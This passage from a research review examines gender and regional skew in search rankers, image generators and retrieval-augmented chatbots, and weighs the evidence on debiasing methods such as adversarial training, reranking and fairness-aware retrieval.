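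Rohrbach and colleagues ran experiments in which 1,388 people saw search pages of politicians. Participants who saw pages with very few women or non-white politicians estimated these groups' share of seats at roughly ten points lower. Those with lower estimates also tended to give such candidates a lower chance of winning and to feel less strongly that government listens to people like them. The researchers deliberately made these pages more skewed than the real Google pages in their audits, which largely matched the legislatures. The experiments therefore show the effect an extreme page could have and don't measure the effect of Google's actual pages.

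Metaxa and colleagues varied the proportions of women and of people of colour on a page of search results, then asked participants about the occupation and whether they would belong in it. The answers depended on both proportions and on the participant's own race and gender. According to the summary by Gleason and colleagues, the pages affected participants' interest in the occupation and whether they expected to feel valued there.

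### Images and text

Since most rankers of biographies work on text, it matters whether these findings hold for text. Guilbeault and colleagues compared images with text across 2,986 categories of people. On their scale from −1 to 1, the average lean towards men was 0.14 in Google images and 0.03 in text. The text figure comes from word vectors trained on Google News articles, not from search results, and reflects how often a category such as "banker" occurs near male rather than female words. The researchers also rescaled it so that the most male and most female categories sit at the two ends. The comparison is evidence that online text is less gendered than online images, but it provides little evidence about how search engines rank either.

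The experiment used live searches and recruited 450 Americans, of whom 423 finished. One group looked up 22 occupations in science, technology and the arts on Google Images and uploaded a picture for each. Another group looked up the same occupations on Google News and uploaded written descriptions. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. All participants then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men.

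On a scale from 0 (no association with either gender) to 1 (the strongest possible), the image group's associations were 0.06 stronger than those of the text and control groups, which differed from each other by only 0.001. An extra group that used the ordinary Google search bar instead of Google News had the same result as the text group.

Skewed text results may still affect beliefs despite this result, because the text that participants found was often neutral. A description of a job need not mention anyone's gender. The descriptions in the image group were much more gendered, by 0.42 on the same scale. Biographies are rarely neutral, so the participants who uploaded gendered material are a better guide to their effect. Their associations averaged 0.35 for text and 0.41 for pictures, so pictures went with modestly stronger beliefs. Nobody in the experiment read a page of ten biographies,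 which a search for "famous doctor" might return, often with photographs beside the text.

Most of these experiments measured beliefs minutes after participants saw the page, and such effects may fade. Guilbeault and colleagues also gave participants an implicit association test, which measures how much faster people pair men with science and women with the liberal arts than the reverse. Right after the searches, the image group scored 0.11 higher than the control group. Three days later, only the image group still scored significantly higher than the control group. The researchers call these results suggestive, because psychologists disagree about the test's reliability, and the gap between the image and text groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). *Who's a CEO?* notes that other research has found lasting effects from many small exposures, but the 2015 study did not test for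 them.

### When searchers add a gender

Raj, Craswell and Mitra (2023), in *Patterns of gender-specializing query reformulation*, studied Bing search logs for cases in which someone added a gender to a query. They considered several possible reasons. The first page of results might have shown too few people of one gender. The person might also have been following a habit, described by linguists, of stating only what is unexpected, as in "male nurse".

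The added words sometimes corrected the gender skew of the original page and sometimes reinforced it. Either way, they typically made it easier to reach the result the person chose. How often people added a gender, and which one, depended on the topic. Logs record what people typed but not why, so it is unclear from the study how many were reacting to a skewed page.

Gleason and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their much smaller panel, with sequences such as "fall outfits", "fall outfits for women" and "fall outfits for black women". Reworded queries were more likely than first attempts to contain a word for gender, race or ethnicity. The share of searches for people that included the word "Black" was about 9 percentage points higher among Black participants than among others. This suggests that some searchers have to do extra work to find people who look like them.

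Rewording a query helps only users who notice that something is missing, and it doesn't always work. The male skew that Guilbeault and colleagues measured persisted when they searched explicitly for female and male versions of each category. In *Campaigning through the lens of Google*, image searches for women candidates returned as many men as women.

### Systems that answer from memory

A search service ranks existing documents, while a language model without access to search produces an answer from patterns learned in training. Many chatbots can do both, and users may not know which method produced a particular list of doctors. A list from search depends on the documents and the ranker, whereas a list produced without search depends largely on whom the training text mentioned and how often.

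In *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023) measured the probability that language models would continue the words "I live in" with each of 127 countries. They repeated this with 955 phrasings of the same idea and compared the probabilities with the number of English speakers in each country. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave Canada nine times the probability of Pakistan, although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. Adjusted for the number of English speakers, Canada's probability was about 35 times Pakistan's.

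The researchers counted a country as erased if its share of English speakers was more than three times its predicted share. Nigeria, Pakistan, Uganda, Eswatini and Madagascar met this definition in every model they tested, while 105 countries did not meet it in any. The predictions closely matched how often the training text mentioned each country, and larger models did little better. All the models date from 2023 or earlier.

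The same method would also work for rankings of people. A researcher could repeatedly ask a chatbot to name ten famous doctors, with search on and then off, look up each name in Wikidata, and compare the shares by gender and country with a reference list. Comparing the results with search on and off would show how much of any gap comes from the model's training and how much from the pages it retrieves.

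Image generators also work without retrieving documents, and two of them gave opposite results for the same jobs. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) compares Ideogram with OpenAI's DALL·E 3 on occupations grouped by women's share of the workforce in Finland:

| Occupations | Women in Ideogram's images | Women in DALL·E 3's images |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% women | 98% | 47% |
| Mostly women | 65% | 9% |
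| Balanced | 48% | 3% |
| Mostly men | 35% | 0% |
| Under 10% women | 8% | 2% |

Ideogram's images closely matched the Finnish labour market, while DALL·E 3 drew mostly men even for jobs that women dominate. A finding about one system is therefore a poor guide to another, even when both do the same task. Blanket claims about AI search deserve similar caution. For example, the GDELT Project's blog post *Gender & Race Bias In Multimodal Image Embedding Models* asserts that generative search engines return almost exclusively white men for "ceo", a claim that should be tested with a careful audit.

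The largest recent audit of language models is *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, January 2026). The researchers gave models sentences and changed only the name in each. One sentence describes a country whose funding claims collapsed when its partners tried to verify them, and the model has to label the country as credible or not credible. The correct label is the same whether the country is Sweden or Algeria. The researchers ran about 1,000 sentences for each of 12 tasks through 16 models in English, Russian and Chinese, using the names of politicians, companies and countries, which produced 1.9 billion data points. The audit did not test search or memory.

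For each sentence, they compared the model's score for one name with its scores for all the others:

$$\delta=\frac{\text{score with this name}-\text{average over all names}}{\text{standard deviation over all names}}$$

The models favoured Western and wealthier countries over the Global South. The preference was stronger in larger models and weaker in those trained to follow instructions, and it persisted when the prompts were in Chinese or Russian. For one of the models, scores from the artificial sentences correlated at 0.88 to 0.98 with scores from real text, so the invented wording does not explain the pattern.

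Dividing by the standard deviation makes the size of the effect hard to judge. If a model's scores for a sentence averaged 0.94 with a standard deviation of 0.01, a country with a score of 0.92 would get a δ of −2 even though the model gave it the same label as every other country. The audit shows that a country's name can change a model's judgement of otherwise identical text, but it didn't test how models name or rank people. A language model that reranks biographies, or picks names from retrieved pages to write an answer, could show the same preference when choosing doctors.

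## Attempts to correct the skew

Unlike outside auditors, researchers who run their own rankers can change one part of the system, such as the training examples or the order of the final list, and measure the skew again. If the skew shrinks, that part probably contributed to it. They also have to check relevance, because a ranker that returns random passages can look balanced.

### Changing the training examples

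The wrong answers used to train a ranker are usually picked at random from the unmarked passages in BM25's top 1,000. In *A Light-weight Strategy for Restraining Gender Biases in Neural Rankers* (2022), Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues instead chose 12 of the 20 wrong answers for each question because they had the most gendered wording. The ranker should then learn that strongly gendered wording is a sign of a wrong answer.

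With this 60% setting, a BERT reranker's MRR on ordinary MS MARCO questions fell by 3%, from 0.369 to 0.358. Higher percentages caused a statistically significant drop in MRR. On the 1,765 neutral queries from 2020, the reranker's NFaiRR, which rewards passages without one-sided gender wording, rose from 0.776 to 0.867.

The balance between male and female wording improved much less. Across the three larger models tested on those queries, the gap between NFaiRR and its maximum of 1 shrank by 41% to 46%, but the yes/no version of ARaB, which measures the net lean, fell by only 10% or 11%. This is probably because the ranker learns to avoid both male and female wording, so passages about men and women move down together and the mix among the rest hardly changes.

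The method suits queries like "how important is a governor?" better than queries like "famous doctor". When a query asks for a person, many of the most gendered candidates would be biographies, and the method would train the ranker to treat them as wrong answers, even those that answer the query well.

Another option is to change which passages are marked relevant. Seyedsalehi and colleagues report that Bigdeli's team called for relevance labels free of gender stereotypes in 2021. Annotators could reread the passages and mark good biographies that the original editors missed, or balance the marked passages by gender. If marked and unmarked passages had the same gender mix, the ranker would not learn to use gender from the labels, though it would keep the associations from its earlier language training.

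### Hiding gender from the model

AdvBERT, from Rekabsaz and colleagues, targets those earlier associations. It adds to a BERT reranker a small second network, the adversary, which learns to predict from the reranker's vector for the query and passage whether the text contains gendered wording. Training adjusts the two parts in opposite directions:

$$\text{adversary: minimise } L_{\text{adv}}\qquad\text{encoder: minimise } L_{\text{rel}}-\lambda L_{\text{adv}}$$

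Here *L*_rel is the error in predicting relevance, *L*_adv is the adversary's error, and λ sets how strongly the encoder (the part that produces the vector) works against the adversary. If training succeeds, the vector can still be used to predict relevance but not whether the text is gendered. About 79% of the training texts had no gendered wording, and the adversary predicted poorly until the researchers used equal numbers of gendered and non-gendered texts.

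For the better of two small BERT models, NFaiRR on the 215 socially sensitive queries rose from 0.854 to 0.931, while MRR fell from 0.216 to 0.160. The researchers saved 80 versions of this model, with different strengths and lengths of training. A gentler version reached an NFaiRR of 0.900 with an MRR of 0.215, achieving more than half of the NFaiRR gain with almost no loss in MRR.

In an earlier pilot, the same team deleted gendered words from the queries and passages, but the results became no fairer. One explanation is that other content in a gendered passage raises its rank. Similarly, De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifier could still guess a person's gender after they removed names and pronouns.

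Part of AdvBERT's gain may come from worse ranking. A random shuffle of BM25's top 200 scores 0.948 on these queries, so anything that adds noise to a ranking tends to raise its NFaiRR. The problem is clearer in a side-by-side comparison by Seyedsalehi and colleagues, who used MiniLM, another small language model, on the same queries:

| Method | MRR | NFaiRR | ARaB (yes/no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.160 | 0.811 | 0.110 |
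| AdvBERT | 0.009 | 0.985 | 0.001 |
| CODER | 0.015 | 0.934 | 0.031 |
| Bias-aware penalty | 0.167 | 0.845 | 0.069 |
| Gendered negative examples | 0.160 | 0.960 | 0.014 |
| Separate gender component | 0.188 | 0.866 | 0.057 |

In 2022, Zerveas and colleagues proposed CODER, which scores all the candidates for a query together and adds a training penalty when passages that are not gender-neutral score highly. The same year, Seyedsalehi's group proposed a bias-aware penalty that applies only to gendered passages that are also irrelevant.

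AdvBERT and CODER appear to produce the most balanced rankings, but they had almost stopped ranking by relevance. Randomly ordering 200 candidates that include one labelled passage would give an MRR of about 0.015. Seyedsalehi and colleagues checked the low figures with the methods' developers, who confirmed them. The loss of relevance from adversarial training seems to vary a great deal between attempts. For BERT-Mini on these 215 queries, three papers report that MRR fell after AdvBERT from 0.216 to 0.160, from 0.205 to 0.152 and from 0.166 to 0.043.

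The milder penalty kept relevance intact but achieved a smaller gain. The gendered negative examples did better on both relevance and lean than they had with larger models, where the net lean barely changed. MiniLM started with a larger lean on these queries, which left more to remove.

The last row shows Seyedsalehi and colleagues' own method, which splits the vector into two parts, trains one to predict relevance and the other to predict gender, and ranks with the relevance part alone. This raised MRR with MiniLM but lowered it from 0.166 to 0.140 with BERT-Mini.

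They also tested this method on 1,405 queries about men and 1,405 about women. The uncorrected ranker had an MRR of 0.394 on the queries about men and 0.318 on those about women. Separating out gender raised both, to 0.409 and 0.351, and narrowed the gap from 19% to 14%. This is useful evidence because MRR does not count gendered words, so the method can't raise it just by avoiding them. Most of the gap remained, which fits Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' conclusion that such gaps come largely from the documents or the questions.

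### Adjusting gender at search time

All these methods fix the strength of the correction during training. Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, built a ranker whose operator can change it afterwards. A Backpack language model stores several vectors for each word, called senses, and represents a text as a weighted sum of them:

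$$o=\sum_{j}\sum_{\ell} m_\ell\,\alpha_{\ell j}\,C(x_j)_\ell$$

Here *C(x_j)_ℓ* is sense ℓ of word *j*, α is the weight the model gives that sense in this text, and *m_ℓ* is the researchers' control weight.

The researchers looked for the senses that carry gender by comparing the vectors of opposite words, such as *he* and *she*, one sense at a time. A sense separates the genders strongly if the two vectors point in opposite directions. They set *m* to a value λ for the two most gender-sensitive senses and left it at 1 for the rest.

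Halving the weight of those two senses (λ = 0.5) lowered MRR on MS MARCO by about 3%, from 0.334 to 0.325. On the 1,765 neutral queries, it reduced RaB over the first ten results by about a sixth, from 0.047 to 0.039 in the yes/no version and from 0.064 to 0.053 in the frequency version. The remaining skew may come from the collection or from gender information in the other senses.

Before any correction, the Backpack ranker leaned about as much as BM25, which scored 0.048 on the yes/no version. The Backpack ranker's MRR was far higher, at 0.334 against 0.194. The researchers also trained a conventional GPT-2 ranker of the same size but do not report its lean, so it is unclear whether the Backpack design itself reduced the lean before the weights were adjusted. Unlike Chen and colleagues' steering experiments, this one measured how much the adjustment reduced relevance.

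### Reordering the results

The most direct correction reorders the ranker's output without changing the ranker. Suppose a ranker returns ten biographies for "famous doctor", three of them about women, with the relevance scores below. The target is to give women 30% of the exposure, matching their share of the results.

| Place | Exposure weight | Original order | Reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Man, 0.90 | Man, 0.90 |
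| 2 | 0.63 | Man, 0.89 | **Woman, 0.84** |
| 3 | 0.50 | Man, 0.87 | Man, 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.43 | Man, 0.86 | **Woman, 0.80** |
| 5 | 0.39 | **Woman, 0.84** | Man, 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.36 | Man, 0.83 | Man, 0.86 |
| 7 | 0.33 | Man, 0.81 | Man, 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.32 | **Woman, 0.80** | Man, 0.81 |
| 9 | 0.30 | Man, 0.78 | **Woman, 0.77** |
| 10 | 0.29 | **Woman, 0.77** | Man, 0.78 |

The weights add up to 4.54. In the original order, women receive (0.39 + 0.32 + 0.29) / 4.54, or 22% of the exposure. Moving them to places 2, 4 and 9 raises their share to 30% and keeps the order by score within each gender. The sum of the scores, each multiplied by the weight of its place, estimates the quality of the ranking. It falls from 3.87 to 3.85, or by 0.4%. If assessors had marked all ten biographies as equally relevant, nDCG would not change.

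This is consistent with the evaluation by Ekstrand and colleagues, in which reordering Wikipedia articles lowered nDCG by only 0.005. One method in that evaluation gave each group places in proportion to the total relevance score of its articles. In the example, women would get 29% of the places (2.41 / 8.35). Any error in the scores carries over to the target, so if a ranker underrates women, their target will be too low.

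With only three women among the ten, reordering also can't raise their share of exposure above 47%, which is what they would get in the first three places. To reach half, the system has to bring in women from further down the shortlist, whose scores may be much lower.

A ranker's scores are only estimates, and in *Predictive Uncertainty-based Bias Mitigation in Ranking*, Heuss, Cohen and colleagues (2023) use the uncertainty in them to decide which results to swap with little loss of ranking quality. They treat each score as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which they can estimate for an already trained ranker. They then raise the scores in the group they want to promote to μ + ασ and lower the others to μ − ασ, without changing the order inside either group. A larger α allows more swaps.

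In the example, suppose σ is 0.02 for everyone and α is 1. The first woman's score rises from 0.84 to 0.86, while the men at 0.87 and 0.86 drop to 0.85 and 0.84. She moves from fifth place to third, behind the top two men, whose scores drop to 0.88 and 0.87. The method makes large changes only where the ranker was unsure. Heuss and colleagues used it to promote passages without gender bias, not biographies of women. They report that it balances neutrality and relevance better than the methods they compared it with, including some that retrain the ranker.

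### Widening the pool

Reordering the results cannot add a doctor whom the first stage failed to retrieve, but expanding the query can bring in more people. A common technique, pseudo-relevance feedback, takes useful words from the top results, adds them to the query and searches again. If the top results for "famous doctor" were mostly biographies of nineteenth-century European surgeons, the added words would probably retrieve more such biographies.

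In 2021, Bigdeli and colleagues proposed a method for revising search queries that takes gender bias into account. Seyedsalehi and colleagues report that it reduced bias without making the results less relevant, but it works only with non-neural ranking methods such as BM25.

A system could also run a separate search within each group's biographies and merge the lists. This guarantees candidates from every group that has biographies in the collection, but it requires a record of who belongs to which group. Some of the experiments on answer-writing systems use this method.

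### Systems that write answers from search results

Many chatbots first retrieve documents and then write an answer based on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A skewed shortlist of documents can skew the answer without the user ever seeing the shortlist.

The experiment most similar to a search for "famous doctor" is in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026). It used four neutral question templates for each of 55 occupations, a total of 220 questions. For example, one question is about a person whose work as a philosopher had impact, and the options are Plato and Susanne Langer, who both fit. The system retrieves introductions from Wikipedia biographies of historical figures and must choose one of the two names.

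The researchers scored each component from −1 (always a man) to 1 (always a woman). The collection scored −0.491, so about 25% of the biographies were of women. The retriever, a dense model called GTE-base, scored −0.8, so its top result was about a woman 10% of the time. This drop is similar in size to the one in the earlier hypothetical calculation. The two percentages are not strictly comparable if some occupations have many more biographies than others, because each occupation counts equally in the questions but not in the collection.

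Two of the four language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, never refused to answer, which makes their results easy to read. The table shows how often each one chose the woman:

| Set-up | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 46% | 37% |
| Two retrieved biographies | 10% | 12% |
| Two biographies, corrected | 51% | 49% |
| Five retrieved biographies | 17% | 26% |
| Five biographies, corrected | 43% | 45% |

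Llama chose women almost as often as men without retrieval, but it chose a man 90% of the time when given two retrieved biographies. Most of the skew in its answers therefore came from the collection and the retriever. For Qwen, a smaller part of the skew was present before any search.

To correct the answers, the researchers first measured how much the gender of the person in each position of the shortlist affects the answer. They controlled the mix of women and men at each position, recorded the model's choices, and fitted a straight-line model:

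$$\text{lean of the answers}\approx b+\sum_{p=1}^{k} w_p E_p$$

Here *E_p* is the average gender balance at position *p*, *w_p* is the influence of that position, and *b* is the model's own lean. Llama was most sensitive to the first positions and Qwen to later ones. The algorithm, FARO, searches for the most relevant shortlists whose predicted lean is no more than 0.1 in either direction.

In practice, the lean was within that limit in nine of twelve combinations of model and shortlist length. The three combinations that exceeded it all used five biographies, where the straight-line model is less reliable. The relevance score is 1 for the original shortlist and 0 for the worst possible one. Llama's score fell to 0.89 with two biographies and 0.99 with five, and Qwen's fell to 0.83 and 0.95.

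The target applies to the whole set of questions, so a system that always chose a man for surgeons and a woman for nurses could meet it. Refusals count as balanced, which makes Gemma 2 look more balanced, since it refused more than half the questions with five biographies even before correction. The results also don't show whether any of the models would name different people if allowed to write a list freely.

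Kim and Diaz (2024), in *Towards Fair RAG*, tried a correction that needs no gender labels. Their retriever varies the order from one request to the next, so that equally useful documents take turns near the top. It draws each place in the ranking by lottery, with chances proportional to

$$e^{\,s^{\alpha}}$$

where *s* is the document's retrieval score on a scale from 1 to 2, and α sets how strongly the lottery favours high scores. For two documents with scores of 2.0 and 1.9, the better one comes first 53% of the time at α = 1, 60% at α = 2 and 95% at α = 4. At α = 8 the order is practically fixed.

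One study tested 12 combinations of retriever and language model on seven tasks, such as classifying academic papers or writing text in a user's style. When the rankings varied mildly, answers were at least as good as with a fixed ranking in all 12 combinations on one writing task and in 8 of 12 on a classification task, though most differences were not significant. Nearly random rankings made the answers clearly worse.

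More equal retrieval usually also led to more equal use of sources in the answers, although the answers drew on fewer of the retrieved documents overall. Kim and Diaz used older, fairly small language models and did not group documents by gender or place. A lottery also preserves part of any skew in the scores, since a biography that the retriever scores too low is still less likely to be chosen.

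### Objections and replies

The most common objection to these corrections is that they make search worse, and the evidence is mixed. AdvBERT at full strength lowered MRR by about a quarter in its developers' own tests, but reordering results does little harm when there are many good answers. Bigdeli and colleagues describe their losses on neutral queries as not significant, but MRR fell by 3% to 9% in five of six comparisons, which looks like a small but real loss.

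The measure of relevance can also exaggerate the loss in relevance caused by a correction. On MS MARCO, a corrected ranker scores lower whenever it promotes a good passage that has no label. Zhao and colleagues measure relevance by the scores of the same retriever that put men first 90% of the time. If that retriever scores biographies of women too low, part of the reported loss comes from the correction working as intended.

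Whether a balanced page misrepresents history depends on the target for exposure. In the ten-result example, women make up 30% of the people on the page and receive 30% of the exposure, so the correction does not change men's or women's share of the record. Zhao and colleagues use an equal target, which in their collection would give the average woman's biography about three times the exposure of the average man's. They defend this target only for their paired questions, where both names are valid answers, and say that it is not a general rule.

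The objection to an equal split is reasonable for "famous doctor", where fame is part of the query, but much weaker against a target based on the people who fit the query. Matching the existing record is not neutral either, so Ekstrand and colleagues chose a compromise target.

Corrections that reorder people also require a label for each person's gender or origin. For Joseph Lister this is harmless, since encyclopedias already publish both. For living people who are not public figures, such as job applicants, collecting the data creates risks. Guessing the labels is not safe either. Heuss and colleagues cite research in which fair-ranking methods that relied on inferred labels lost their fairness guarantees and sometimes left the disadvantaged group worse off. Methods that work on wording, such as AdvBERT and the Backpack ranker, do not need labels for individuals, and neither does Kim and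 Diaz's lottery.

The hardest objection to answer is that a method may improve only the measure it was designed to improve. Bigdeli and colleagues select training passages by their gendered words, then evaluate the ranker with measures that count gendered words. AdvBERT is trained on labels from the neutrality formula behind NFaiRR. These measures can give a perfect score to a page with no people on it, so a method could score well by removing biographies from the results. The narrower gap between men's and women's queries in Seyedsalehi and colleagues' test is one of the few gains on a measure that does not count words. A stronger test would rank real biographies and compare women's share of the exposure before and after correction. None of the methods that retrain or redesign a ranker has been tested this way.

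Those methods also target only gender, not where people come from. In principle the Backpack method could use pairs of country names, and AdvBERT's adversary could predict a region, but nobody in these studies tried either. Reordering is easier to adapt. Heuss and colleagues' method can give each group its own strength of correction, although Zhao and colleagues' formula handles only two groups. Some of the runs that Ekstrand and colleagues scored in 2021 reordered results by continent, though this kind of correction can't count people with no recorded continent towards any region's share.
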